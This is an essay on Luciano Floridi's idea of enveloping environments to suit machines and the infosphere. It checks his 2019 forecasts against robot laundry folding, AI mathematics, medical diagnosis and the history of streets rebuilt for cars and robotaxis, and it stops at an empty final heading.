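# Enveloping the world for AI, and the idea of the infosphere

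## What it means to envelop an environment

A dishwasher has no hands and could not wash dishes at an ordinary sink, so manufacturers put a simple machine, a pump with rotating spray arms, inside a waterproof box with racks that hold each dish where the water will hit it. The owner still scrapes, loads and unloads the dishes. Inside the box, the machine washes them well, often better than the owner would.

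Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information and digital technology, calls this kind of arrangement enveloping. To envelop an environment is to change it to fit the abilities of a machine, rather than the other way round. Floridi (2015), in *Present and Foreseeable Future of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the dishwasher as a simple example. Inside its box, the machine needs no skill and only has to follow a long routine. Floridi later developed this exchange of skill for routine into a general account of which tasks artificial intelligence (AI) will master. He claims that AI succeeds largely because people have been rebuilding their surroundings around what machines can do. If this is right, people may be reshaping roads, warehouses, websites and even laws to suit machines, and it matters whether this leaves the people who also use them better or worse off.

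### The robot's envelope

Floridi took the word "envelope" from industrial robotics, where it has a geometrical meaning. *Industrial Robots and Robot System Safety*, an older chapter of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) technical manual, defines a robot's working envelope as "the volume of working or reaching space". An OSHA directive defines it slightly differently, as the volume the robot would sweep out if it made every movement it could be programmed to make.

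The current edition of the chapter, OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, divides this volume into three, each inside the one before:

- **Maximum space** is the volume that takes in the furthest designed movements of every part of the robot, including the tool on the end of the arm and whatever the tool is holding.
- **Restricted space** is the portion of the maximum space to which limiting devices, such as mechanical stops, confine the robot. Its edge lies where the robot would come to rest after the device acts, so it includes the stopping distance.
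- **Operating space** is the portion of the restricted space that the robot actually uses while it runs its program.

Suppose a robot arm can swing through a full circle. An engineer fits a stop that limits it to half the circle, plus the short distance it needs to brake. The arm's program moves it back and forth between a conveyor and a press, using only part of that half as its operating space. A worker who watches the arm for an hour learns the operating space, which is smaller than the space in which the arm could hit somebody.

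This is one reason factories put robots behind fences. OSHA lists others: robots can make fast or powerful movements well beyond their own base, a change in the workpiece or the environment can alter otherwise predictable movements, and a complex program may contain motions so rare that nobody nearby expects them. According to *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023), the traditional industrial robots that spread through car plants from the 1960s mostly worked in cages or cells, apart from people. The first robot-related death in the United States happened at a car plant in 1979, when an arm that retrieved parts struck a worker. The robot kept working, and nobody found the worker for 30 minutes.

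A death five years later shows why the maximum space has to cover every part of the machine. *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984), an alert from NIOSH, the US government's workplace safety research institute, describes a die-casting operator with fifteen years' experience who had finished a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier. A safety rail closed off two sides of the robot's work envelope. The operator got past it, presumably to clear scrap metal from the floor, and the back end of the robot pinned him against a steel pole. The spot was outside the arm's working zone, and he apparently thought it was safe.

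NIOSH recommended gates that stop the robot when someone opens them, with sensors as a backup, and floor markings to show where the robot moves. It also warned companies planning to replace a worker with a robot that the robot often needs more space than a person doing the same task. This was an early, practical recognition that an envelope can take away floor space people used to walk on.

Fences did not end the deaths. Layne searched US records of fatal work injuries and found 41 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2017, 83% of them involving stationary robots. In 24 of the 41 cases, somebody was doing maintenance on the robot. Where the records gave the type of maintenance, it was usually clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Layne did not count hours of exposure, so we cannot work out from these figures how risky a robot cell is. But the pattern makes sense, because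 a cell keeps people out only while everything inside it goes to plan, and someone has to go in when something jams.

A fence therefore protects people from the robot and helps to keep the robot's surroundings as its program assumes them to be. If the program assumes that a part will always lie in the same place, somebody has to make sure that it does. Floridi's idea builds on this second function, which does not require a fence. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, a trade article on the 2025 revision of the international robot safety standard, a robot cell can rely on safety scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions. ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, reports a related change in the US version, which no longer treats "collaborative robot" as a type of robot and focuses on the application instead. This seems sensible, because whether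 an arm can safely share a room with people also depends on its tool, its task and the layout of the room. OSHA similarly notes that companies can use small, harmless-looking robots in very dangerous applications.

### From the factory to the house, the office and the street

For an engineer, a robot's envelope depends on how the robot is built and installed. Floridi uses "envelop" as a verb, meaning to arrange an environment so that a machine can succeed in it. This can be any environment, including one that a robot arm can't reach.

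In *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, an editorial for the journal *Philosophy & Technology*, Floridi (2011) arrives at this idea by asking how unintelligent machines manage to cope with a complex and unpredictable world. He judged that AI had been astoundingly successful as engineering, where it tries to reproduce the results of intelligent behaviour, but called it "a dismal disappointment" as cognitive science, where it tries to produce intelligence itself. This was puzzling because many people had assumed that a machine would need real intelligence, or at least the beginnings of it, to cope with such a world.

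Floridi argued that drones and driverless vehicles were moving around more easily because their surroundings had become better suited to machines of limited ability, not because the machines had become intelligent. At one time, a buyer got the envelope with the machine, as with a dishwasher, or a company built it inside a factory. By 2011, in Floridi's view, enveloping had spread to every part of life, and people had been doing it for decades without fully realising it.

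The verdict on cognitive AI dates from 2011, the year IBM's Watson system beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and now seems dated. The point about surroundings does not depend on that verdict, because a machine can succeed thanks to a convenient environment whether or not it is intelligent. A more capable machine would probably need less help, though.

Floridi widened the claim in *Enveloping the World*, a 2013 lecture to a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. He argued that people still think of digital technologies as tools for dealing with the world, when these have become "environmental forces" that shape it. One of his examples is financial markets, where all the relevant data, and sometimes the only data, are in a form that machines can read, and software can decide and act on them in fractions of a second. These markets have no physical enclosure, but a trading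 program in one is in much the same position as a spray arm in its box, because everything it has to deal with arrives in a form it can handle.

The lecture describes the trend as cumulative, with more sensors, satellites, radio tags on goods, documents and people online every day, "in a word, more enveloping". A warehouse owner puts a radio tag on a crate for a machine's benefit, but someone who writes a document or joins a social network usually does not do so for a machine, even if one later uses the result. Floridi counts both as enveloping, on the ground that a large enough stock of data lets software deliver a translation or recommend a restaurant without understanding either. That may well explain why the software works, but counting both makes it hard to say what would *not* be enveloping. For any particular case, it helps to ask what somebody changed, and whether they changed it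 for a machine.

Floridi calls the resulting environment the infosphere. He modelled the word on "biosphere", the region of the planet that supports life, and uses it for the whole environment of information: everything that consists of information, the people and machines that process it, and all their properties, interactions and relations. It is wider than cyberspace because it includes information that is offline or on paper. Floridi also uses the term "re-ontologising", which means changing what a thing or environment is, and not only how people use or see it. He argues that digital technologies are re-ontologising the infosphere while the infosphere is becoming the world in which people live. He says readers can replace both terms with others if they prefer, and whether "infosphere" adds anything to "enveloping" is disputed.

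### What worries Floridi

Enveloping is useful, as Floridi says, but he also sees a risk in it. In his 2011 editorial, he writes that technologies may shape our physical and conceptual surroundings and oblige us to adjust to them, since this is "the best, or sometimes the only, way to make things work". In his 2013 lecture, he asks whether these technologies will enable and empower people or force them to adjust.

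The wording covers two distinct situations. Adjusting may be the *best* way to make things work, in which case people have alternatives but also have reason not to use them, or it may be the *only* way. The first situation can turn into the second without anyone intending it, for instance when a shop that has added self-service tills later removes the last staffed one.

Floridi explains how enveloping works with a parody of a marriage in which divorce is not an option. One partner, A, stands for the machines, and the other, H, stands for the humans. A does more and more of the housework but is stubborn, intolerant of mistakes and unlikely to change. H is adaptable, and is growing lazier and more dependent on A. If the marriage works, it is because the couple have arranged it around A, and H's behaviour changes to suit A even though A never intended it to.

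This has little in common with the better-known fear that a superintelligent AI will take over. Floridi says that enveloping has "nothing to do with some sci-fi singularity", a hypothetical point at which machines surpass human intelligence and change the world beyond recognition. In the marriage, A has so much influence because A is rigid, and a cleverer, more flexible partner could compromise with H.

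The domestic example is the Roomba, a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner. Floridi imagines people building houses with round walls and buying furniture with longer legs so that the robot can clean properly, and admits he would like a more Roomba-friendly house. Most rooms are already square for a similar reason. Bricks, concrete and the circular saw make straight walls cheaper to build, so builders followed the technology rather than residents' choices. I think this is Floridi's most useful example because it weakens the worry as well as supporting it. People have adjusted to square rooms for generations, and it is hard to name anyone who is worse off.

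Floridi therefore does not ask people to stop adapting their surroundings to technology. The 2015 paper describes three responses: reject the worst distortions, knowingly accept those that do not matter or will not last, and design better technology. Longer furniture legs are an example of the second. Floridi stresses design most, and the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the 2013 lecture also ends with a call for solutions that lower "anthropological costs", the burden that adapting to a technology places on people.

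### Drift from human needs

Square rooms show that adjusting to a technology is not in itself a harm. Something more has to go wrong, and "drift from human needs" is a name for it: a lasting change that makes an environment serve machines better and some people worse, without those people having chosen it. Every part of the definition matters. A temporary diversion for a trial of driverless buses is not drift, and neither is a change that leaves everyone better off, or a sacrifice that people knowingly make for themselves. Four questions help to tell whether a given case qualifies:

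1. What did people change for the machine?
2. What did people gain, and what did they lose?
3. Who decided on the change, and who paid for it?
4. Can people undo it?

Enveloping is a good trade in the case of the dishwasher. A household gives up a cupboard's worth of kitchen space and some freedom in its choice of plates, and saves time every evening. The people who decide to make this trade are usually the ones who accept its drawbacks, and they can go back to washing by hand whenever they like because they still have a sink.

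The die-casting robot of 1984 is a less clear case. The company had installed it in an existing production line, where it lifted parts out of one machine and carried them to another. The robot may have spared somebody an unpleasant job, but it also left a stretch of floor that a person could no longer safely clean while the line was running. Employers normally choose and pay for such equipment, but an operator bore the danger. As a remedy, NIOSH proposed a more complete envelope, with better barriers and more clearance around the machine. The company could have undone the change only by removing the robot. Whether this amounts to drift depends on what the operators did before the robot arrived and whether anyone consulted them, and NIOSH recorded neither.

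## Chess, football and laundry: Floridi's 2019 forecasts and what happened

In *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be*, Floridi (2019) turned enveloping from a description of what people had already done to their surroundings into a forecast of where AI was likely to succeed next. He predicted that engineers would make progress by turning tasks that take skill into tasks that take computation, mostly by changing the setting. He also expected AI to do best where it could generate its own training data, as it can in chess but not in football. The paper names particular machines, including some for laundry, so we can check its forecasts against what had happened by late 2026.

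### Success without intelligence

In 1955, four scientists proposed the Dartmouth summer project, the founding event of AI research, to make machines behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. Floridi bases his argument on a literal reading of this definition, in which it concerns only how a machine behaves and leaves open whether the machine is intelligent. The chess app on his phone, for example, beats him without having to think the way he does.

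In an abstract posted under the same title a year later, Floridi (2020) calls AI "a divorce between agency and intelligence", where agency means the ability to solve a problem. Once the two are separated, an engineer no longer has to copy the way a person does a job and can use any method that produces the result, including changing the job's surroundings.

### The map of difficulty and complexity

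To predict which jobs this approach will work for, Floridi rates tasks for complexity and difficulty, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Complexity is the number of computing steps and the amount of memory a task takes. Computer scientists have an agreed way to measure it, using an idealised computer called a Turing machine. Difficulty is the skill a task takes, and it has no agreed measure, so Floridi borrows from research on how people learn to move, which separates gross motor skills such as jumping or kicking a ball from fine ones such as writing or using a tool. He stipulates the rest.

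| Task | Complexity | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Turning on a light | low | low |
| Tying shoes | low | high |
| Washing dishes | high | low |
| Ironing shirts | high | high |
| Playing chess | high | low |
| Playing football | low | high |

Chess counts as easy because anyone can learn the rules in a few minutes, and as complex because playing it well takes a lot of computation. Machines are very good at handling complexity but bad at handling difficulty. Floridi therefore expects successful AI to rely on enveloping to turn difficult but simple tasks, like tying shoes, into easy but complex ones, like washing dishes, even if the complexity rises enormously.

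Floridi's own example is the shoe. In 2017 the chief executive of Adidas, Kasper Rorsted, said that no technology existed for putting a lace into a shoe. The year before, Nike had launched a shoe that needs no tying because a sensor, a battery, a motor and a set of cables tighten it around the foot. Suppose, using invented numbers, that tying an ordinary lace has a complexity of 0.1 and a difficulty of 0.9. In the Nike shoe, complexity rises to 0.5 because software has to read the sensor and calculate the right pressure, but difficulty falls to 0.1 because the motor only has to pull a cable. On Floridi's account, the change would be worthwhile even if complexity had risen to 0.9, since machines can easily run more computing steps but lack dexterity. The shoe now depends on software, however, and Floridi mentions in a footnote that strange things happen when the software fails.

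Robots have since begun to lace ordinary shoes. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, describes a ByteDance system that threads laces through eyelets with 83% success, about five times slower than a person. A Google DeepMind robot succeeded 70% of the time on an easy version of the task and 40% on a messy one. Neither company showed its robot working on unfamiliar shoes. Rorsted's remark is now out of date, but redesigned shoes were on sale at least a decade before a lacing robot could be.

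One weakness of the map is that it rates washing dishes as easy. Floridi's reason is that even a philosopher can do it, but that test would also make tying shoes easy, and he lists dishwashing among the tasks that need fine motor skills. Washing a wine glass by hand takes a careful grip on something wet and fragile. The dishwasher makes the job easy, so the rating already assumes that a machine does it.

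This matters because the theory can become circular. If "difficult" just means "beyond today's machines", then machines fail at difficult tasks by definition. To keep the theory testable, we should rate a task by the skill it takes in an ordinary, unaltered setting. When machines come to succeed at the task, we can then ask whether somebody changed the setting or the machines acquired the skill.

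### Why chess differs from football

The other half of the forecast concerns the data AI systems learn from. Floridi distinguishes historical data, which people record from the world, from synthetic data, which is generated entirely by an AI system, with hybrids in between. Deep Blue, the IBM program that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, drew on a database of grandmasters' games. AlphaZero, a later program from DeepMind, had only the rules and played against itself. It played 44 million training games in nine hours and became the best chess player in the world. By comparison, a standard collection of games selected from the whole recorded history of chess holds about 6.3 million.

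AlphaZero could do this because the rules of chess are constitutive, meaning that they create the game and fix every permitted move. A program that has the rules can therefore generate any legal game. The rules also determine who has won, so the program can learn from the result of each game.

The rules of football are constraining, meaning that they limit what players may do in an activity that existed before the rules were written. They don't specify how a wet ball comes off a defender's shin. A simulation of football therefore has to get the physics, the bodies and the weather from somewhere else, and a system trained on it learns a model of football that may be wrong. Floridi borrows the mathematician Norbert Wiener's joke that the best model of a cat is another cat, and preferably the same one. A chess program works with the game itself rather than a model of it.

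Floridi therefore predicts that if people can turn a process into a game with constitutive rules (he calls this "ludifying" it), AI will generate its own data and become the best player in the world. He treats this as a form of enveloping. Brain tumours are his counterexample, because nobody knows the exact "rules" by which they grow, and perhaps nobody ever will. No program can therefore generate realistic tumours from scratch as AlphaZero generated chess games.

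Floridi predicted that where the rules are missing, AI would remain dependent on records of the world, with the problems of access, privacy and coverage that come with them. He did not predict that AI would fail in such fields. The same paper reports that a DeepMind system learned from only 14,884 eye scans to make referral recommendations as good as specialists' or better.

Floridi called the idea of a team of androids winning the World Cup science fiction. Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University reports in Robohub's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) that human-shaped robots played football at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. One robot there ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, nearly a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record. Fung points out that sprinting is hard but clearly defined, since the track is predictable and the finish line doesn't move. He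 suggests doing the laundry as a test of whether a robot is useful.

### Boxes, androids and a robot on wheels

Floridi also used laundry as a test. In 2012 a team at Carlos III University of Madrid built TEO, a human-shaped robot that is 1.8 metres tall and weighs about 80 kilograms. It can climb stairs and open doors, and it can iron a shirt if someone lays the shirt on the board. A team member predicted that people would have robots like TEO in their homes, but Floridi strongly doubted it. He expected machines like Effie and FoldiMate to prevail. These are boxes that take in wrinkled clothes and return neat ones, though he acknowledged that they might be expensive and might not always work well.

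These box-shaped machines did badly. Barely a month after Floridi's paper appeared, the company behind Laundroid, another folding machine of this kind, went bankrupt. Engadget (2019) reported that a version shown the previous year had struggled with basic T-shirts from outside a carefully prepared basket. According to The Robot Report, FoldiMate's founder was still promising a machine for under $1,000 by the end of 2019. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain set out to assess whichever robot did each task best, whatever its shape, and the laundry folders they covered included neither FoldiMate nor Effie.

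A box worked for dishes but not for shirts because plates keep their shape, while cloth changes shape whenever anything touches it. A dishwasher doesn't have to detect how each plate is lying, but Laundroid had to find the sleeves of a crumpled shirt, so its box reportedly contained robotic arms and an image-recognition database. The box didn't make the task easier. This fits Floridi's theory quite well, since an enclosure only counts as an envelope if it does, but it also means that he picked a poor example.

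Robots with arms got much better at folding. In *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry*, the humanoid robot maker Figure described how its robot learned to fold towels without human control in 2025. The company used the same AI system it had built for handling packages and changed only the training data. Rivière and Denain report that robots from the company Physical Intelligence succeeded with 95% of T-shirts and shorts and 75% of harder items such as jeans. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in a 24-hour run with 99.4% success, and the company's robots folded over 200,000 towels in three months of commercial use. Towels and napkins are uniform, so a commercial laundry is already a little like an envelope.

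The best laundry-folding result so far comes from Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026), which tested the company's home robot, Memo, in ordinary bedrooms in homes it had never encountered. Memo made 785 attempts at folding nine types of garment, from leggings to blouses, and succeeded in 99.1% of them. Successful folds took a median of 2 minutes 13 seconds. Clothes started in a heap on the bed or in a basket. Nobody collected data in the home beforehand or adjusted the system for it. Human graders took off a star for each kind of flaw, such as edges more than two inches out of line, and gave 98.3% of the folds at least four stars out of five. The test left out socks, bras and underwear.

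Memo, the robot described in humanoid.guide's *Sunday declares laundry “solved”* (2026), has wheels, two arms and a telescoping spine, and costs the company around $20,000 to build. It is neither a box nor an android, so Floridi was right to doubt that a laundry robot needs a human shape. But he was wrong, at least about folding, on the more important question of whether a robot's surroundings must be adapted to it, because Memo succeeds in rooms that nobody has rearranged.

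Sunday's account of the training helps to explain how. The engineers gave several versions of the model the same final round of training, but varied how much each had already learned from recordings of people's movements. The version trained without the recordings succeeded in 96% of trials in familiar surroundings and 14% in unfamiliar ones. The version trained on the full set succeeded in 100% of trials in both. The recordings came from people wearing sensor gloves, more than 2,000 of them in some 500 homes, according to humanoid.guide. In Floridi's terms, Sunday did exchange difficulty for complexity, since a great deal of computation now replaces manual skill. But it did so by training the machine rather than changing the bedroom, an approach Floridi's paper hardly considers.

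Robots closer to TEO are also on the market, though they need more human help than their appearance suggests. The best known is NEO, a $20,000 humanoid from the company 1X. Merritt (2026), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, lists unloading the dishwasher and watering plants among its chores, but adds that it still needs help. In July, Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, described new hands for NEO that can sense touch and control their force, but judged that it still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores. The Russian technology magazine Компьютерра reported in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) that by October NEO was on sale and controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset. The remote operator supplies the skill that the robot lacks.

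People seem to want such machines anyway. Euronews' *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (2026) reports a waiting list for humanoid cleaning at €26 an hour, and Frandino (2026), in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, describes a San Francisco company betting on humanoids in cluttered homes. Customers can order Weave's Isaac 1, a robot designed to sort laundry, make beds and tidy rooms, for $7,999 or $449 a month, according to PYMNTS's *Weave’s $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* (2026). All of these companies are selling machines meant to work in homes as they are.

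But folding is only one step in doing the laundry. In October 2026 Fung wrote that no robot could yet reliably handle the whole process, from carrying the basket and sorting the clothes to hanging, folding and ironing them. Broader tests show a similar gap between short tasks and whole household activities. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* cites a Stanford review in which the best method achieved 89.4% on a benchmark of short tasks in a controlled simulation, while the best team completed 12.4% of the tasks on a benchmark of realistic household activities. The research institute Ai2 reports that its own robot model averaged 20.6% on a simulated test of household manipulation.

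Rivière and Denain conclude that autonomy works where the environment is "controlled or forgiving" and struggles elsewhere. Floridi said something similar in 2019. Memo shows that autonomy can extend to environments where it used to struggle, so far for one chore.

### Proofs and patients

Mathematics is a better test of the forecast about rules, because people have given it constitutive rules. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a mathematician writes each step of a proof in a formal language, and the program accepts or rejects it. In the talk *Lean*, de Moura (2026), the system's chief architect, describes theorem proving as a game. Only a small core of the software has to be trustworthy, and anyone can export a proof and check it independently. AI systems can therefore practise by attempting a proof, receiving the checker's error messages and repairing the proof. *AI for Mathematics*, a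 digest of recent work, describes this loop as one of the main directions in the field.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) reports that it solved them for less than $2,000 each in computing, though OpenAI did not disclose how many other problems it had tried without success. The company published versions of the proofs in Lean. Kakaes reported in *Transformation*, a column for *Quanta*, that in September 10,000 AI agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians settled the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the six remaining Millennium Prize problems, by finding a "singularity" in the equations that describe how fluids flow.

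This fits the 2019 forecast well, though not exactly. AlphaZero started with only the rules, whereas these models also learn from what people have written. OpenAI reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with a general-purpose reasoning model. When the company later submitted proofs to First Proof, a test on research problems, people chose the best of a few attempts for some of the problems. In AlphaZero's case, the rules of chess determined which games it had won. Unlike the rules of chess, the rules of proof don't supply a goal, so a person or system still has to decide which theorem is worth proving.

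Medical diagnosis has no constitutive rules, as Floridi's tumour example illustrates, and AI has done very well at it too. In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) reported that Microsoft's diagnostic system solved up to 85% of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, more than four times the rate of experienced physicians, and reached correct diagnoses more cost-effectively. The test used 304 interactive cases and a panel of 21 American and British doctors, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*.

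AI can therefore beat experts at tasks that have no constitutive rules. Floridi had already said this was possible with historical data, but the simpler lesson a reader might take from his paper, that AI masters games and struggles elsewhere, is wrong.

In such a test, however, the AI or the doctor asks questions, orders medical tests, receives answers and commits to a diagnosis, which the researchers compare with the correct one. The test has moves, an end and a score, and it leaves out practical problems such as missed appointments. The researchers have ludified the consultation, or turned it into a game, as far as they could without knowing the rules of disease.

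Lean can check a proof of something that no human has ever proved, but a case file can confirm only a diagnosis that doctors have already established. A new idea about a disease has to wait for evidence from patients. The two sets of results come from different systems and different measures, so we can't use them to measure how large an advantage constitutive rules give. They do suggest that the advantage lies in being able to go beyond what people already know and quickly find out whether the step was sound.

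### Does the argument need machines without intelligence?

In an earlier newspaper article, *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, Floridi wrote that a Turing machine "lacks the intelligence even of a mouse". Readers who have just read about the Navier-Stokes problem may find this hard to accept. The theory of enveloping would be in trouble if it depended on this claim.

The argument mostly does not depend on the machine being unintelligent. It requires a machine with uneven abilities, a setting that somebody can change, and a change that is easier than improving the machine. Similar conditions hold for intelligent beings. A nurse lays out a surgeon's instruments in a fixed order, which lets the surgeon concentrate on other things and doesn't imply that the surgeon lacks intelligence.

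Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, described the same choice between making the machine flexible and smoothing its environment decades before Floridi did. He saw it as a matter of engineering and cost, and was not trying to deny that machines could think. *Models of Environment* (2016), a chapter on his work, argues that his models of thinking always covered both a system's inner workings and the constraints its surroundings place on it. On this reading, a system that manipulates symbols can support thought only if it adapts to its environment.

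The premise about intelligence does affect how long enveloping will last. If machines can never become flexible, people will have to keep adapting the environment to them for as long as they want the machines to work. Otherwise, people can choose between adapting the environment and making the machines more flexible, and the better choice may change from year to year.

### The generality objection

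The most serious objection to treating enveloping as the future of AI is that people rearrange environments because machines are limited. Floridi concedes that more sophisticated machines need less enveloping, and calls this a trade-off. Machines have become far more capable since he wrote. Doors, stairs, cupboards and written instructions already suit people, and a machine that can use them doesn't need the environment changed. Rebuilding is expensive and annoys residents, so buyers will prefer a general-purpose machine once it works. Enveloping would then be a temporary phase, useful while machines were clumsy, and the worry that environments will gradually stop suiting people would fade.

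Memo is good evidence for this generality objection. A theory built on dishwashers would not have led us to expect 99.1% in unfamiliar bedrooms. The skill is also not confined to a fixed routine. Sunday gave separate copies of the model one demonstration each of a new folding technique, and every copy could then apply its technique to a garment it had not encountered in that training.

A defender of Floridi can reply that general machines depend on a great deal of preparation that is not visible in the finished product. Sunday needed sensor gloves in hundreds of homes. BGR's *China's Robot Schools Are Training Humanoids To Fold Clothes And Wipe Tables* describes programmes in China set up to make robots repeat such chores. Mathematicians wrote more than 50,000 lines of extensions to Lean, by de Moura's count, and AI systems now benefit from their work. On this view, general models still rely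 on an enveloped world, where people have digitised what they know and do, and have set up tasks so that a machine can check whether it has succeeded.

This is the best reply available, and it preserves Floridi's explanation of why AI succeeds, but it gives less support to his worry. A family that wears sensor gloves for a few weeks can take them off, and their home is unchanged. A mathematician who dislikes Lean can keep using paper. Preparing data may raise problems of privacy or pay, but it need not leave anyone living in a place that suits machines better than people. If most enveloping moves from streets and buildings into training data, there will be less of the drift that rearranged surroundings can cause.

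Whether it does move depends partly on who controls the space. A household would have to pay for its own alterations, and it changes its furniture, clothes and habits whenever it likes, so a general machine has a clear advantage. A company that runs a warehouse can alter the floor once for thousands of robots, and a road authority can do something similar for driverless vehicles. They can choose between a capable robot in an ordinary setting and a cheaper one in a setting arranged for it, and making robots more capable doesn't automatically favour the first option. The capable robot may well be faster in the arranged setting too.

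Even at home, a general-purpose robot does not necessarily replace the envelope, which for washing up is the dishwasher. In Rivière and Denain's review, the humanoid that comes closest to washing up is a Figure robot that puts plates and glasses in the dishwasher, adds detergent and starts the cycle.

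## Roads and driverless cars

### How streets became roads for cars

A century ago, American cities rearranged their streets to suit a machine, the human-driven car. Before that, people walked in the roadway, traded from carts and let their children play there. In an article on History News Network, the historian Peter Norton explains that drivers, rather than pedestrians, were responsible for avoiding collisions. This worked while traffic moved at 5 to 15 miles an hour, because a driver at that speed can usually stop in time.

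Car owners wanted to go faster. In 99% Invisible's *The Modern Moloch*, Norton recounts that by 1923 motor vehicles were killing 17,000 to 18,000 people a year, three quarters of them pedestrians. Half of the pedestrians killed in cities were children under 16. In *Street Rivals*, Norton (2007) cites a 1920 *Milwaukee Journal* item in which readers were asked where "the kiddies" could play.

Cities could have changed the car instead. In 1923 Cincinnati voted on whether to require a device in every car that would limit its speed to 25 miles an hour. The car trade campaigned against the proposal, and voters rejected it. In *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*, Norton describes how Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, warned fellow motorists of "almost unbearable restrictions" on driving. To prevent them, Hayes proposed persuading city people that streets were for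 vehicles.

The word "jaywalker" helped change people's minds about what streets were for. A "jay" was a country person who didn't know how to behave in a city, so the word made an ordinary way of crossing the street look ignorant. According to Bunk's *Peter Norton*, a page of excerpts from articles on this history, in 1912 Kansas City became the first American city to arrest jaywalkers, and a later Los Angeles traffic ordinance became the model for the country. By 1930, according to Norton, quoted by the University of Virginia (2006), most people agreed "readily or grudgingly" that streets were chiefly for motor traffic. Norton argues in *Fighting Traffic* that this change of mind had to come before the physical rebuilding. In Floridi's vocabulary, people first re-ontologised the street, meaning that they changed what it was.

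Motorists, whose clubs had money and organisation, gained speed, and manufacturers gained a market. Many walkers later bought cars and benefited too. Children, who had no vote, lost a place to play, and people on foot lost the shortest way across and the presumption that a collision was the driver's fault. This comes close to drift from human needs as defined earlier, though some people accepted their losses willingly. Given how fast cars were driven, keeping walkers out of their way probably also saved lives, but the dispute was about whether cars should be driven that fast.

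Some of this has been reversed. Kansas City repealed its jaywalking ordinance in 2021. Since 2023, California police can no longer ticket jaywalkers who cross safely, and New York City legalised crossing outside a crosswalk in 2024. Barcelona has gone further by closing some of its inner streets to through traffic. Jaywalking laws can be repealed quickly, but suburbs laid out on the assumption that everyone drives will last for generations, and main roads in Los Angeles are still too dangerous for children to play in.

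### Floridi's prediction and the pogo stick

Floridi wrote in 2019 that driverless cars will become a commodity "the day we can successfully envelop the environment ...". He found it plausible that an airport shuttle could drive itself, because an airport is highly controlled and therefore easy to envelop. He did not expect the school bus that serves his village to do the same. Its driver has to cope with country lanes, snow, missing signals and a lack of satellite coverage, and Floridi thought it most unlikely, though not impossible, that anybody would envelop such an environment. He added that engineers were rethinking vehicles together with their surroundings, and removing the driving seat rather than putting a robot in it.

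A dispute the year before had raised the question of whether pedestrians would be part of the envelope. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher on the board of the driverless-car company Drive.ai, told the technology site The Verge that safety depended on more than the quality of the AI. When someone raised the problem of a person bouncing along on a pogo stick, he answered that companies should work with governments to ask people to be lawful and considerate, instead of building an AI to solve it. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba, objected on his blog that the industry had promised to eliminate road deaths and was now making that promise conditional on everyone else changing their behaviour.

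Ng had a point, since every driver relies on other people being fairly predictable, and no car will ever be able to handle everything. But history supports Brooks, because although asking people to be considerate is harmless, a similar request in the 1920s became an offence, which changed who took the blame.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board chiefly blamed the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone. It also found that the software's designers had made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians. The design assumed that people would follow a rule that motor clubs had promoted a century earlier.

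### Envelopes made of data

An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of roads, weather and other conditions in which it is designed to work. This domain is part of the definition of Level 4, the most advanced automation now in service. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) explain in *Rise of the machines* that a Level 4 vehicle does all the driving and needs no human driver, but only within its specified conditions.

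Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs most of the American robotaxis discussed below, defines its operational design domain partly by a boundary on a map, which it can move without changing the road. In the spring of 2026 Waymo stopped using freeways, and it began to return to them more than two months later, at the end of July, though the freeways themselves had not changed. Strictly speaking, a company that draws such a boundary is choosing an environment rather than changing one, so an operational design domain on its own is a weaker form of enveloping than the dishwasher's box.

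Before a robotaxi service opens in a district, people drive cars with sensors around it to record its lanes, kerbs, crossings, signs and signals. A driverless car then compares what its sensors detect with this stored map to work out its precise position, and can concentrate on whatever the map does not contain, such as a cyclist or a parked lorry. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts regard Waymo's safety record as limited because its cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The map is a real addition made for the machine, but it does not alter the street or require pedestrians to walk differently.

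The cars also get help from people. When a Waymo car is unsure of a situation, it can stop and send a question to a remote assistant, who answers but does not drive the car. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 161,824 stops with remote assistance in California in the third quarter of 2026. That is about 4 for every 100 rides, or roughly one every 200 miles. Waymo has argued to the state regulator that nobody can tell whether the car needed the help unless an expert reviews each stop. The count still gives a rough idea of how often the cars rely on human judgement, and the rate per mile did not fall between the second and third quarters.

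Floridi's prediction is easy to confirm if the environment includes a map and a call centre, but much harder if it includes only the physical surroundings. The cars themselves do not look like the ones he describes. Waymo's Jaguars are ordinary production cars with added sensors, and they still have a driver's seat, which is left empty.

### Robotaxis in late 2026

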